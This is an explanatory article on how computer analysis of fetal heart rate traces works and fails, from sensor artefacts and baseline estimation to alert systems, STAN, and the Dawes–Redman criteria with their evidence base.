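| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Echoes or electrical activity from the heart | Raw signal | The sensor slips or picks up the mother |
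| Beat detection | Raw signal | Heart rate, often four values a second | The rate is doubled or halved |
| Artefact removal | Heart rate | Heart rate with gaps | Real dips disappear, plausible errors stay |
| Gap filling | Heart rate with gaps | Unbroken curve | Filled stretches hide what happened |
| Baseline estimation | Curve | Reference level | The baseline follows decelerations down |
| Feature measurement | Curve and baseline | Counts, depths, durations, variability | Small errors push a value across a cut-off |
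| Rules | Features | Category or alert | The alert is false, late or missing |

### From echoes to beats

An ultrasound monitor estimates the interval between heartbeats by autocorrelation rather than by timing individual beats. It compares a short stretch of the echo signal with delayed copies of itself and takes the delay that gives the best match as the interval. At 140 beats per minute, the interval is 429 milliseconds. A delay of 857 milliseconds, or two beats, also matches well, and if the monitor selects that delay, the trace shows 70 beats per minute. The monitor can also double the rate, because each beat produces more than one burst of echoes as the heart contracts and relaxes. If it matches one burst with the next, it counts every beat twice.

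If the trace shows half the true heart rate, a healthy fetus's heart appears to have slowed suddenly, which can lead to an unnecessary emergency response. Doubling can hide a real slowing, because a rate of 70 beats per minute appears as a normal 140.

A scalp electrode mostly avoids this problem, because the monitor times each beat from the R wave, a sharp spike in the heart's electrical signal. Mendis and colleagues put the median signal loss in the first stage of labour at about 1% with an electrode and 5 to 8% with ultrasound. In the second stage, it is 3 to 4% with an electrode and 9 to 20% with ultrasound. Vaginal examinations and pushing can still disturb an electrode. Staff usually avoid electrodes before 32 weeks or when the mother has a blood-borne virus.

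Electrodes on the mother's abdomen can also pick up the fetal heart's electrical signal, without breaking the membranes. In the studies that Mendis and colleagues review, heart rates from abdominal electrodes agreed with those from the scalp electrode 81 to 83% of the time, compared with 62 to 73% for ultrasound, but the studies compared only the stretches where the device extracted a heart rate. Varisco and colleagues list four abdominal electrode products, which regulators have approved only in some parts of the world.

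The choice of sensor affects how accurately a program reads the heart rate. In *Relative accuracy of computerized intrapartum fetal heart rate pattern recognition by ultrasound*, Hayes-Gill, Martin and colleagues (2020) recorded 30 women in labour with ultrasound, abdominal electrodes and a scalp electrode at once. They ran the same program on each signal, which isolated the effect of the sensor, and treated the scalp electrode as correct. With ultrasound, the baseline was wrong by more than 10 beats about 14% of the time, compared with 1% for the abdominal electrodes. In the first stage of labour, ultrasound also produced about three false small decelerations every two hours and missed one real one. The maker of the abdominal monitor paid for the study and helped design it.

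### The wrong heartbeat

If the fetus moves out of the ultrasound beam, the monitor may pick up the mother's pulse instead. This error is harder to spot than doubling or halving, because the trace shows a real heart rate with natural variability. A labouring woman's pulse can exceed 110 beats per minute, the lower limit of normal for a fetus. It also tends to rise when she pushes, and these rises can look like healthy fetal accelerations when the fetus is under most stress.

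*The proportion of birth asphyxia associated with maternal heart rate artifact* (Oppenheimer, Colussi and colleagues, 2026) found that this error had produced a falsely reassuring trace in more than a third of the birth asphyxia cases examined, mostly while the mother was pushing. Nothing in the medical records showed that staff had recognised the error in any of these cases.

One safeguard is to record the mother's pulse separately, usually with a finger probe, and compare the two rates. Tarvonen, Markkanen and Tuppurainen (2024), in *Intrapartum cardiotocography with simultaneous maternal heart rate registration improves neonatal outcome*, studied 213,798 deliveries. Staff used ultrasound alone in 38%, ultrasound with a recording of the mother's pulse in 29%, and a scalp electrode in 33%. Newborns did better when the monitor recorded both rates. The women were not randomised, so other differences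 in their care may explain part of the benefit.

A monitor can display two different heart rates even when both signals come from the mother. *Safety spotlight* (2025), from England's maternity safety investigators (MNSI), describes a case in which this probably happened. The finger probe's reading lagged by up to 12 seconds, so the two numbers on the screen differed, and staff took this as proof that they were hearing two hearts. Software that compares the rates moment by moment would make the same mistake unless it allowed for the lag.

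A wireless monitor can pick up the heartbeat of a different baby. NHS Scotland's *Wireless Cardiotocograph (CTG) monitoring* (2022) describes a machine with a wired transducer that unexpectedly switched to wireless mode and printed the trace of a baby in the next room. The machines in the two rooms were set to different channels, but both had defaulted to the same radio frequency. Nobody was harmed, although staff did not immediately notice. In 2026 the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published a review of wireless systems that use radio channels, which identified signal crossover, erroneous traces and dropouts as risks to patients, according to TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Radiofrequency (RF) Safety Considerations for Wireless Cardiotocography (CTG) Monitoring Systems* (2026). Software cannot detect a crossover by analysing the heart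 rate, because the trace is a valid recording of another baby, so the equipment has to check which transducer the signal comes from.

### Deleting errors and filling gaps

Most programs begin by deleting values that a fetal heart is unlikely to produce. Mendis and colleagues report typical limits of 50 and 200 beats per minute. When neighbouring readings differ by more than 25 beats per minute, some programs also delete everything from the jump until five readings in a row differ by less than 10.

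Hayes-Gill's program averages the heart rate over 3.75-second epochs, converts each average to an interval between beats, and deletes any interval more than 1.55 times, or less than 0.6 times, the average of the previous three. For a fetus with a steady rate of 140 beats per minute, or 429 milliseconds between beats, it would delete any epoch with an average rate below about 90 or above about 233.

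| What the next epoch contains | Average rate | Interval | Ratio to previous | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved readings throughout | 70 | 857 ms | 2.00 | Deleted |
| Halved readings for half the epoch | 105 | 571 ms | 1.33 | Kept |
| The mother's pulse | 95 | 632 ms | 1.47 | Kept |
| A real, very abrupt fall | 85 | 706 ms | 1.65 | Deleted |

The rule removes the most obvious error but leaves two others. It also deletes a real fall in heart rate if the fall is abrupt enough. Most decelerations develop over several epochs, so the rule would keep them, but tightening its limits to exclude the mother's pulse would delete more of them.

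Many programs then fill signal gaps shorter than about 15 seconds by drawing a straight line or a smooth curve between the readings on either side, and skip longer gaps. A straight line has no variability, so filling many small gaps this way makes the fetus look less reactive than it is. A line across the lowest part of a dip makes the dip look shallower.

The contraction curve is often of poorer quality than the heart rate signal. Mendis and colleagues found that most studies of computer analysis leave it out, while a few replace its unreliable parts with zeros. Without this curve, software lacks the contraction timing it needs to recognise late decelerations.

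In *CleanCTG*, Wong, Albert and Jones (2025), working in Oxford, tried to replace fixed deletion rules with a learned model. They added five kinds of error to clean recordings made before labour, then trained the model to identify and correct each kind. They used 818,400 one-minute segments for training and testing. The model doubles heart rates recorded at half their true value and halves those recorded at twice their true value. It generates replacement signal for missing data, spikes and stretches where the monitor picked up the mother's pulse.

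Wong and colleagues then tested how well it detected errors in 10,190 minutes of real traces that clinicians had annotated. These annotations also show how common each error is before labour:

| Artefact | Share of one-minute segments |
|---|---|
| Missing signal | 25.5% |
| Mother's pulse | 6.6% |
| Isolated spikes | 4.0% |
| Doubling | 0.23% |
| Halving | 0.09% |

Detection was perfect on the artificially corrupted traces. The AUC on the real traces was 0.95, with a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 94%. Only 32 segments contained doubling or halving, too few to show how well the model detects either in practice.

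Repairing an error is harder to test than finding one, because the true fetal heart rate during a real error is unknown. Wong and colleagues could therefore measure the accuracy of the repairs only on the artificial errors. When they cleaned 933 recordings before passing them to the Dawes–Redman system, which analyses traces taken before labour, its specificity rose from 80.7% to 82.7% and the median time to a decision fell by a third. During labour, gaps are longer and decelerations far more common. A model that learned to fill gaps from calm recordings might replace a lost deceleration with a normal heart rate, so it would need separate testing on recordings from labour.

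### Missing signal as a warning

Deleting gaps in the signal and filling them in both assume that the gaps carry no information. FIGO considers a trace acceptable if less than 20% of the signal is missing, and Hayes-Gill's program ignores any half hour with less than 15 minutes of data.

*Impact of missing electronic fetal monitoring signals on perinatal asphyxia*, from 2025, found that the adjusted odds of asphyxia were 2.2 times as high in Australian births with more than 37% of the signal missing as in those with less missing. In a Czech dataset, the odds were 4.1 times as high in births with more than 34% missing.

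A 2026 study in the *International Journal of Gynecology & Obstetrics* analysed signal loss from scalp electrodes and ultrasound separately. *Fetal monitor signal loss warns of asphyxia risk* (Yesil, 2026) summarises its results from 46,662 labours at 36 weeks or later. The main group was 32,242 labours in large Australian hospitals, where 2.67% of babies met the study's criteria for sustained asphyxia. When a scalp electrode lost more than 30% of the signal, the odds of asphyxia were two to three times as high as when ultrasound lost little, depending on the statistical method. That amounts to one additional case for every 44 such births. The size of the effect varied when the researchers repeated the analysis in the other two groups.

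A link is plausible because very strong contractions, swelling of the fetal scalp and fetal movement can all break the electrode's contact, and some of these accompany a difficult labour. But the groups being compared differ in both the sensor used and the amount of signal lost. Staff often attach an electrode because the ultrasound trace is poor or already worrying, so these babies may have been at higher risk before any signal was lost. Statistical adjustment can account only for the reasons that staff recorded. Signal loss is also heaviest late in labour, when asphyxia is more likely anyway.

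Yesil argues that developers should give their models the amount of missing signal as an input instead of cleaning it away. This seems sensible, since missing signal can help predict an outcome without causing it. But the model may learn a hospital's habits, such as when its staff choose to attach an electrode, and perform badly where habits differ. When an electrode that normally loses 3 or 4% of the signal suddenly loses a third of it, the midwife should check the baby as well as the wire.

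### The circular baseline

Software measures decelerations from the baseline heart rate, but it has to exclude them when it calculates that baseline because they would lower the average. Finding either one therefore depends on having found the other.

One way around this is to start with a rough baseline, mark and remove the decelerations, recalculate the baseline, and repeat until nothing changes. The result can still depend on the starting baseline. In an invented ten-minute stretch with four contractions, the heart rate is 145 beats per minute for six minutes in total. Two contractions each bring a one-minute dip to 126, and the other two each bring one to 115.

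Suppose that program A starts from the plain average of all ten minutes:

(6 × 145 + 2 × 126 + 2 × 115) / 10 = 135.2

Under FIGO's 15-beat rule, a deceleration must then fall below 120.2, so only the dips to 115 count. After removing them, the program averages the remaining eight minutes:

(6 × 145 + 2 × 126) / 8 = 140.25

The cut-off rises to 125.25 beats per minute. The dips fall only to 126, which is still less than one beat per minute above it, so nothing changes and the program stops. Program B instead starts from the flattest stretches, where the rate is 145.

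| | Final baseline | Cut-off | Decelerations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 140.25 | 125.25 | 2 |
| Program B | 145 | 130 | 4 |

Both answers are self-consistent, because averaging the signal without A's two decelerations gives A's baseline, and averaging it without B's four gives B's. A clinician would almost certainly choose B, but the definition alone doesn't rule out A. The choice also changes the FIGO category. A's decelerations accompany only half of the contractions, too few to count as repetitive, so if the other features are normal, the trace is classified as normal under A but not under B.

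Hayes-Gill's program estimates the baseline with a smoothing filter that largely removes changes happening faster than about once in ten minutes. When the true baseline rises, the filter takes time to catch up, and until it does, the program can misclassify the new level as an acceleration. A faster filter catches up sooner but also follows long decelerations downwards.

The worst case is a fetus that spends most of its time in decelerations. If the heart rate is 115 beats per minute for seven minutes out of ten and 145 for the other three, a program that uses the most common level as the baseline will choose 115. That is within the normal range, and the program will report the returns to 145 as accelerations, a sign of health. A program with this fault would miss the pattern that was most useful for identifying acidaemia in the Swedish study by Fogelberg and colleagues. One remedy is to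 carry forward the baseline from earlier in labour, if there is a good recording from that time.

### Measuring the features

Once it has a baseline, software can count dips in the heart rate (decelerations) and measure their depth and length, but not all programs define them the same way. Hayes-Gill's program recorded a small deceleration if the rate fell by 10 to 20 beats per minute (bpm) for a minute or by more than 20 bpm for half a minute. A large one required a fall of at least 20 bpm for a minute or 40 bpm for half a minute. An 18 bpm dip lasting 20 seconds is a deceleration under FIGO's definition, but this program would not count it.

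There is no exact rule for where a deceleration begins and ends. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assistant Cardiotocography*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked experts to mark traces for training a model, and the same expert marked the same data slightly differently on different occasions. They found that these differences had little effect on their overall results. That seems reasonable for a count of decelerations, but it is less reassuring for a rule that depends on whether a deceleration lasted longer than three minutes or five.

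Measured variability depends on the sensor most of all, because the fluctuations are small and noise adds fluctuations of its own. In Hayes-Gill's recordings, ultrasound overstated short-term variation (STV), the average change in beat interval from one epoch to the next, by 2.4 milliseconds in the first stage of labour and 3.1 milliseconds in the second. The errors were considerably larger when the true value was below 5 milliseconds. Noise can therefore make a dangerously flat trace look healthier, whereas filling gaps with straight lines makes a trace look flatter. The two errors may partly cancel out, but this can't be relied on.

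### Rules and alerts

In the last step, the software compares the measurements with written criteria. Some criteria depend on how long a pattern lasts, so the programmer has to decide in advance how to treat gaps in the signal, which paper guidelines could leave to a clinician's judgement. Suppose a rule calls for an alert after variability has stayed below 5 beats per minute for 50 minutes, and the signal drops out for two minutes at the 40-minute mark. The alert comes 50 minutes after variability fell if the program ignores the gap, and 92 minutes after if it restarts the count.

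Three product lines show how developers have built such systems for labour.

The INFANT trial tested software designed by K2 Medical Systems. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *A multicentre randomised controlled trial of an intelligent system* (2008), describes how it works. The software runs on K2's Guardian system, which displays the trace next to the clinical notes. The software extracts the baseline, variability, accelerations, the type and timing of decelerations, and the contraction pattern, and it takes signal quality into account. It then issues a blue, yellow or red alert, in order of increasing severity. Staff can press a "why" button to see the reasoning behind an alert. The system also keeps a timed record of alerts and staff responses, which the hospital can review later.

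The University of Porto in Portugal developed SisPorto and based its rules on the FIGO guidelines. Its commercial successor, Omniview-SisPorto, shows traces from several rooms on central screens. Mendis and colleagues report that version 4.0 follows the 2015 edition of the guidelines. *A randomised clinical trial of intrapartum fetal monitoring with computer analysis* (Ayres-de-Campos, Ugwumadu and colleagues, 2010) sets out what staff using version 3.5 should consider after each alert.

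| Alert | Meaning | What staff should consider |
|---|---|---|
| Signal loss or mother's pulse | The recording is unreliable | Moving the probe, or checking or attaching an electrode |
| Too many contractions | The fetus may not recover between them | Reducing oxytocin, or relaxing the uterus with a drug |
| Yellow | Not normal, but not usually linked to serious oxygen shortage | Watching closely |
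| Orange | Possibly some oxygen shortage | Correcting the cause, or taking a fetal blood sample |
| Red | Oxygen shortage likely | Correcting the cause at once, or delivering immediately |

The two systems' alert colours do not match. Omniview has no blue alert, K2 has no orange one, and yellow is the middle grade in K2 but the lowest in Omniview. Staff who move between hospitals with different systems would have to relearn what yellow means. Omniview's separate alerts for a bad signal are useful because they prompt staff to check the sensor instead of preparing for surgery.

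In the United States the main product line is PeriGen's PeriCALM, followed by PeriWatch Vigilance. The software marks contractions and heart rate features on the trace and notifies staff when abnormal findings persist beyond limits set by the hospital. These limits let a hospital control how many alerts its staff receive, but two hospitals with the same product may respond to the same trace at different times, and results from one may not apply to the other.

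### What agreement with experts can show

Developers first had to show that such programs read traces competently, so they compared them with experienced clinicians. In 1995 Keith and colleagues gave the K2 system and 17 British experts the same 50 labours to assess. The system agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another, and it was more consistent than they were. Ayres-de-Campos and colleagues also report that SisPorto's measurements agreed well with a consensus of experts.

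Agreement with experts shows that the steps from sensor to category work on ordinary traces, because a program that confused the mother's pulse with the fetus's, or let decelerations lower its estimate of the baseline, would disagree with experts often and visibly. It also suggests that a midwife on a night shift could get something close to an expert's opinion when no expert is available. The program's consistency is less impressive, since fixed rules will almost always give the same result when applied twice to the same recording.

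As with human readers, agreement does not prove accuracy. If a program exactly matched the performance of Farquhar's New Zealand clinicians in 10,000 labours, 20 of which ended in moderate or severe encephalopathy, it would flag 15 of the affected babies and about 3,300 healthy ones.

This kind of test also can't show that a program is better than the experts, because a real danger that only the software noticed would count as an error. And where experts disagree widely, it is easy for a program to fall within their range. A tougher test compares alerts with what happened to the baby. Ayres-de-Campos and colleagues cite evidence that Omniview's alerts strongly predict severe acidaemia, though three of these researchers work for the University of Porto, which receives royalties from the program. Even alerts that predict well help only if they come early enough and staff act on them, which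 is why both K2's system and Omniview went on to randomised trials.

### Adding the electrocardiogram

Some developers concluded that the heart rate alone does not provide enough information. A scalp electrode records the whole fetal electrocardiogram (ECG), and ST analysis uses the shape of that signal as well as its timing. The best-known version is STAN, made by the Swedish company Neoventa.

Each heartbeat produces a tall, narrow group of waves called the QRS complex as the main chambers contract. A lower, rounder T wave follows as they recover, and the ST segment lies between the two. When heart muscle runs short of oxygen, it breaks down its stored sugar to keep working, and the T wave grows taller. The monitor measures this growth using T/QRS, the height of the T wave divided by the height of the QRS complex. If the muscle cannot respond this way, the ST segment may slope downwards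 instead, a pattern called biphasic.

Varisco and colleagues explain that a single fetal heartbeat is too noisy to measure reliably, so the system averages several, most commonly 30, which takes about 13 seconds at 140 beats per minute. The system then compares the ratio from the averaged beats with the same fetus's earlier values. It signals an ST event if the ratio rises briefly, if it rises and stays up for ten minutes or more, or if biphasic segments recur.

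How staff should respond to an event depends on how they have classified the CTG. Under the European guidelines for STAN, they should act on a brief rise in T/QRS of more than 0.10 if the CTG is abnormal, or more than 0.15 if it is intermediate. If the CTG is normal, they can disregard the event. Clinicians often disagree about the classification, so the same objective ECG measurement can lead to different actions. For example, if the ratio rises from 0.08 to 0.20, an increase of 0.12, a midwife who reads the CTG as abnormal should act, while a colleague who reads it as intermediate should wait.

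The method also depends on the CTG when no ST event appears. The system looks for changes in the ECG, and a fetus that was already short of oxygen when the recording began may not show any. Staff are supposed to confirm that the CTG is reassuring before they rely on the ECG, and to deliver a baby whose CTG shows a severe loss of variability even without an ST event. Ayres-de-Campos and colleagues report that babies continued to come to harm in hospitals that used STAN routinely. In some cases staff had misread the CTG, acted too late or not followed the guidelines. In others the ST event came very late or not at all. Users of the method agreed that its main weakness was the visual reading of the CTG.

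Omniview-SisPorto 3.5 removes disagreement between readers by having software interpret both heart rate and ST changes, and its orange and red alerts draw on both. Errors in earlier processing steps can still affect these alerts. If the program sets the baseline too low and misses half of the decelerations, it may classify an abnormal CTG as milder and give too little weight to a genuine ST event.

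## Computer analysis before labour and the Dawes–Redman criteria

The products described so far alert staff when a trace recorded in labour looks abnormal. The best-known program for traces recorded before labour instead checks whether a trace meets a fixed list of conditions for being normal. If the trace has not met them all within an hour, the program advises staff to ask an expert.

Geoffrey Dawes and Christopher Redman released the program in Oxford in 1991 as the System 8000. They had been developing it since 1982, using about 20,000 traces, according to *Computerized Analysis of Antepartum Cardiotocography* (Davis Jones, Cooke and colleagues, 2022), a review that Redman co-wrote. The Oxford group kept adding traces and revising the conditions, now known as the Dawes–Redman criteria, and the latest version draws on more than 78,000 traces. *Performance evaluation of computerized antepartum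 fetal heart rate monitoring* (Davis Jones, Albert and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 120 British healthcare institutions use the algorithm and that it is supplied to over 110 countries.

The computers of the 1980s could not store every heartbeat, so Dawes and Redman averaged the intervals between beats over epochs of 3.75 seconds, the longest that did not distort accelerations or decelerations. This reduced a 64-minute recording at 150 beats per minute from 9,600 beats to 1,024 values, or 16 a minute. Storage is no longer a problem, but the program still averages the intervals this way.

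### Waiting for active sleep

A healthy fetus near term switches between quiet and active sleep one to three times an hour. In active sleep it moves, and its heart rate accelerates and varies widely. In quiet sleep the trace flattens, and neither a clinician nor a program can reliably distinguish this flattening from the loss of variability in a compromised fetus. The Oxford solution is to keep recording until the fetus enters active sleep, which may take up to an hour if the recording starts at the beginning of quiet sleep.

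The program needs a baseline before it can recognise active sleep. It picks a common beat interval from the first ten minutes, ignoring the slowest eighth of the readings so that decelerations are less likely to set the level. It then builds the baseline from readings within 60 milliseconds of that interval and updates it as the recording goes on. This method would not give a correct baseline for a fetus that spent most of its time in decelerations, but that happens mainly in labour.

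For each minute, the program calculates a range by adding the largest rise above the baseline to the largest fall below it. The average of these ranges is called long-term variation (LTV). An episode of high variation is a stretch in which at least five of six consecutive minutes have a range of 32 milliseconds or more, which is about 10 beats per minute at a heart rate of 140. The average range during the episode must also be above the first centile for that stage of pregnancy.

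### The ten criteria

The criteria also use the basal heart rate, which is the average rate during episodes of low variation, and the size of decelerations, measured in lost beats. Lost beats are a deceleration's depth multiplied by its length, so an average fall of 20 beats per minute that lasts one minute counts as 20 lost beats.

A trace passes only if it meets all ten conditions:

1. It has at least one episode of high variation.
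2. Short-term variation (STV) is above 3.0 milliseconds. If it is below 4.5, LTV during the episodes of high variation must also be above the 3rd centile for gestational age.
3. There is no sign of a fast sinusoidal rhythm.
4. It has at least one acceleration. Failing that, the fetus must move at least 20 times an hour and LTV during high variation must be above the 10th centile.
5. It has at least one fetal movement or three accelerations.
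6. In the first 30 minutes, no deceleration exceeds 20 lost beats. In a longer recording, one of 21 to 100 lost beats is allowed, but none above 100.
7. If the recording is shorter than 30 minutes, the basal heart rate is between 116 and 160.
8. LTV is within three standard deviations of its expected value. A trace outside that range can still qualify if STV is above 5.0 milliseconds, the basal rate is at least 120, less than 30% of the signal is missing, and the fetus moves at least once every two minutes during an episode of high variation.
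9. The recording does not end during a deceleration. At 60 minutes, a final deceleration of up to 20 lost beats is allowed.
10. If the recording is shorter than 60 minutes, it does not end with a suspected artefact.

The mother records the movements by pressing a button. The program can recommend stopping after ten minutes, and traces that pass take 16 to 18 minutes on average. If a trace still fails at 60 minutes, the program stops, prints the measurements and the criteria, and advises the operator to seek clinical review.

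Some criteria become less strict as the recording gets longer. A recording with a single deceleration of 30 lost beats fails at 20 minutes but can pass at 35, because by then the program has analysed more of the fetus's normal behaviour. Accelerations are not essential, since up to 40% of recordings from normal pregnancies have none.

A trace can fail the Dawes–Redman criteria in about 60 ways. One is an artefact in the last few seconds, which may mean nothing. Another is a fast sinusoidal rhythm, which can indicate severe anaemia or bleeding and needs urgent attention. A trace that meets three criteria is therefore not necessarily worse than one that meets nine.

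Healthy fetuses fail the Dawes–Redman criteria more often when they are preterm. Hoyer, Kowalski and colleagues (2014), in *Fetal autonomic brain age scores, segmented heart rate variability analysis*, applied the criteria to half-hour magnetic-sensor recordings of 313 healthy fetuses. Of those at 32 weeks or earlier, 80% passed, compared with 89% of those beyond 32 weeks. Some of those that failed would probably have passed if the recordings had run for the full hour.

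Traces that meet the criteria usually look normal to clinicians too. In *A comparison of visual and automated methods*, Hiett, Devoe and colleagues ran the System 8000 on traces from 575 high-risk women and found that 96% of the traces that met the criteria were also normal by the standard visual rules.

### Calculating short-term variation

To calculate STV, the program takes the 16 epochs in a minute, finds the difference between each pair of neighbours, ignores the sign, and averages the 15 differences:

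STV for one minute = (|T₂ − T₁| + |T₃ − T₂| + … + |T₁₆ − T₁₅|) / 15

Here T is the average interval in an epoch, in milliseconds. The program then averages the result over all minutes except those that contain a large deceleration or have lost more than half their signal.

The table shows six invented epochs from each of two fetuses, both with a heart rate of about 140.

| | Average interval in each epoch (ms) | Differences (ms) | Mean difference |
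|---|---|---|---|
| Fetus A | 428, 435, 431, 424, 426, 433 | 7, 4, 7, 2, 7 | 5.4 ms |
| Fetus B | 428, 430, 429, 431, 430, 428 | 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1.6 ms |

If the rest of the recording looked the same, fetus A would meet the second criterion and fetus B would fail it. The two would be hard to tell apart on this measure on a paper trace, because at 140 beats per minute, 3.0 milliseconds is a change of about one beat per minute and 4.5 milliseconds about one and a half.

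A trace with an STV of 3.0 or less cannot pass. Between 3.0 and 4.5, it can pass only if the larger swings during active sleep are not unusually small for the fetus's age. At 4.5 or above, this condition does not apply. The middle range is sensible because STV rises substantially between 20 and 40 weeks, so a value that is low at 39 weeks may be ordinary at 28.

The review by Davis Jones and colleagues cites evidence linking STV to oxygen levels. In one study, doctors took blood from the umbilical cord inside the uterus straight after the recording, and an STV below 3.6 was associated with severe oxygen shortage and acidaemia. In others, STV was related to the pH of cord blood in babies delivered by planned caesarean within 24 hours. These are the most direct tests of the measure, because labour had not altered the baby's condition between the recording and the blood sample.

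STV is reported to more decimal places than its precision justifies. The averaging removes true beat-to-beat variation, so STV doesn't measure it. Ultrasound noise also inflates STV, as it did in Hayes-Gill's recordings, but Dawes and Redman derived their limits from ultrasound traces, so those limits already include the usual amount of noise. A hospital that changed to abdominal electrodes would need to check whether the same limits still applied.

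### What a pass is worth

The 2025 evaluation by Davis Jones and colleagues was the first to test the algorithm at term for its intended purpose, 34 years after its release. The team used Oxford traces recorded in the 48 hours before birth at 37 to 41 weeks. They matched 1,658 traces from pregnancies with an adverse outcome to 1,658 from pregnancies with a normal outcome on the mother's age, body mass index and number of previous births, the baby's sex, gestational age and the time to delivery. An adverse outcome meant at least one of acidaemia, stillbirth, asphyxia, HIE, a low Apgar score, resuscitation, or a long stay in special care.

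| | Adverse outcome | Normal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria not met | 301 | 155 |
| Criteria met | 1,357 | 1,503 |

Specificity was 90.7% and sensitivity was 18.2%. The algorithm passed more than four-fifths of the babies who went on to have an adverse outcome.

Sensitivity also fell as the interval between trace and birth grew, from 23.0% for traces recorded in the last 24 hours before birth to 13.2% for those recorded 24 to 48 hours before. In the earlier window, 9.7% of healthy babies failed the test. Failing babies at random at that rate would give a sensitivity of 9.7%, so for these outcomes the algorithm did only slightly better than chance 24 to 48 hours before birth.

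Half the babies in the study had an adverse outcome, a far higher proportion than in any clinic. The next table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to 10,000 pregnancies with an adverse outcome in 1%.

| | Adverse outcome | Normal outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria not met | 18 | 921 | 939 |
| Criteria met | 82 | 8,979 | 9,061 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,061 pass results, 8,979 were followed by a normal outcome, a negative predictive value of 99.1%. Predicting a normal outcome for every baby, without any test, would be right 99.0% of the time. A pass lowers the risk of an adverse outcome from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 110, and a fail raises it to about 1 in 52.

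The gain from a pass stays small at higher levels of risk.

| Share with an adverse outcome | Normal outcome without a test | Normal outcome after a pass | Adverse outcome after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99.1% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 90% | 90.9% | 17.7% |
| 20% | 80% | 81.6% | 32.7% |
| 30% | 70% | 72.1% | 45.4% |

Davis Jones and colleagues noticed that the predictive values were close to the base rates, but they do not think this makes the algorithm poor. They argue that Dawes and Redman designed it to identify fetuses that are well, which it does in nine cases out of ten, and not to predict illness. They consider it valuable to confirm a probability of more than 99% that a fetus is well, especially since clinicians make many errors when reading traces by eye. They add that a baby can be well during the recording and be harmed later, for example by a sudden event in labour that nobody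 could predict from an earlier trace.

The last point is a fair objection to the study's choice of outcomes. Many of the adverse outcomes probably began in labour. If a fetus was healthy when it was recorded and became acidaemic during a long labour the next day, the pass was correct. Many of the outcomes were also mild. The median five-minute Apgar score in the adverse group was 9 out of 10.

The appeal to specificity is weaker, because a worried mother needs a high negative predictive value, which depends just as much on how many sick babies the test catches. A program that classified every trace as normal would have a specificity of 100%, but its results would be useless to her. The study's figure may also be too high, because the normal group excluded small babies, babies born by emergency caesarean and mothers with pre-eclampsia, all of whom a real clinic would test.

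A pass is therefore reasonable support for waiting when other findings are also reassuring, but it should not outweigh separate evidence of danger, such as poor blood flow in the umbilical cord. Davis Jones and colleagues also tell staff to consult an expert whenever they have doubts, whatever the program's result.

### Stillbirth after a pass or a fail

Preventing stillbirth before labour is closer to the purpose of antepartum monitoring. *The significance of meeting Dawes–Redman criteria* (Bhide, Meroni and colleagues, 2023) examined about 14,000 pregnancies monitored at a London hospital between 2000 and 2020. Most were monitored because the baby was overdue or the mother had noticed fewer movements. The study excluded babies with chromosomal or structural abnormalities and used the last recording in each pregnancy.

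| | Pregnancies | Stillbirths | Rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria met | 13,112 | 20 | 1.5 |
| Criteria not met | 907 | 12 | 13.2 |

The odds of stillbirth were 8.8 times as high after a fail as after a pass (95% interval 4.3 to 18.0). This association is much stronger than in the Oxford evaluation, where a fail roughly doubled the odds of an adverse outcome. Even so, 20 of the 32 stillbirths followed a pass, and about 99% of fetuses with a fail survived to birth.

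Staff could see the results and deliver babies early, so these rates may understate the danger of a failed trace. But the fetuses that failed were about four weeks younger at the recording and so had longer to remain at risk. Bhide and colleagues cite a background risk of 0.2 to 0.5 stillbirths per 1,000 for each further week of pregnancy. Four extra weeks would add at most 2 per 1,000, far less than the observed difference of nearly 12.

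The other criteria seem to add information beyond STV. When Bhide and colleagues excluded the 44 pregnancies with an STV below 3.5 milliseconds, the odds of stillbirth were still 7.6 times as high after a fail as after a pass.

They also advise that a failed trace needs no closer follow-up if STV is 8 milliseconds or more, because the stillbirth rate in that group was not significantly different from the rate after a pass. Of the 279 pregnancies with a failed trace and an STV that high, two ended in stillbirth. That is 7.2 per 1,000, nearly five times the rate in those that passed. Two deaths are too few to show whether the risk is raised, so these data offer little support for the advice.

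### Trials against visual reading

Only randomised trials can show whether using the program saves babies. A Cochrane review, *Antenatal cardiotocography for fetal assessment* (2015), pooled two trials in which 469 women had their antenatal traces read either by computer or by eye. Perinatal mortality (stillbirths and deaths soon after birth) was 0.9% with computer reading and 4.2% with reading by eye, a risk ratio of 0.20.

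An 80% fall in deaths would be extraordinarily large for a change in how staff read a trace. If the two groups were about the same size, the percentages correspond to roughly 2 deaths in one group and 10 in the other, so a few more or fewer deaths in either would change the result greatly.

In *Comparison of visual and computerised antenatal cardiotocography*, Baker, Pilarski and colleagues (2021) found that the Cochrane review had also used an incorrect death rate from one of the trials. They corrected it, added a third trial, and obtained a risk ratio of 0.23 (interval 0.04 to 1.30). The interval is compatible with anything from a 96% reduction in deaths to a 30% increase. After they excluded deaths from congenital anomalies, which monitoring could not prevent, the ratio was 0.27 (0.05 to 1.56).

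The causes of death make it even harder to credit the computer with the result. Across the three trials, which included 497 women, only one death was a stillbirth before labour, and the others came during labour or after birth. Better antenatal monitoring could prevent some of those later deaths by prompting an earlier delivery, but newborns also die from prematurity and other illnesses, and so few deaths could have fallen unevenly between the groups by chance.

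Both trials in the Cochrane comparison date from the 1990s. Since then the Oxford group has revised the software, and care of premature babies has improved. Baker and colleagues also judged all three trials to be at high risk of bias.

At the stillbirth rate in Bhide's London hospital, about one stillbirth would be expected among 497 women, which is what the trials found. Researchers would have to randomise about 40,000 women to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate.

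The evidence on time and workload is mixed too. *Antenatal cardiotocogram quality and interpretation using computers* (2014) describes a trial in 2,869 women at two hospitals outside London, in which the software randomly showed or hid its analysis. It reports that recordings were better when staff could see the computer's advice, and that they could potentially be much shorter. It also calls for a larger trial with tighter rules on when staff may intervene.

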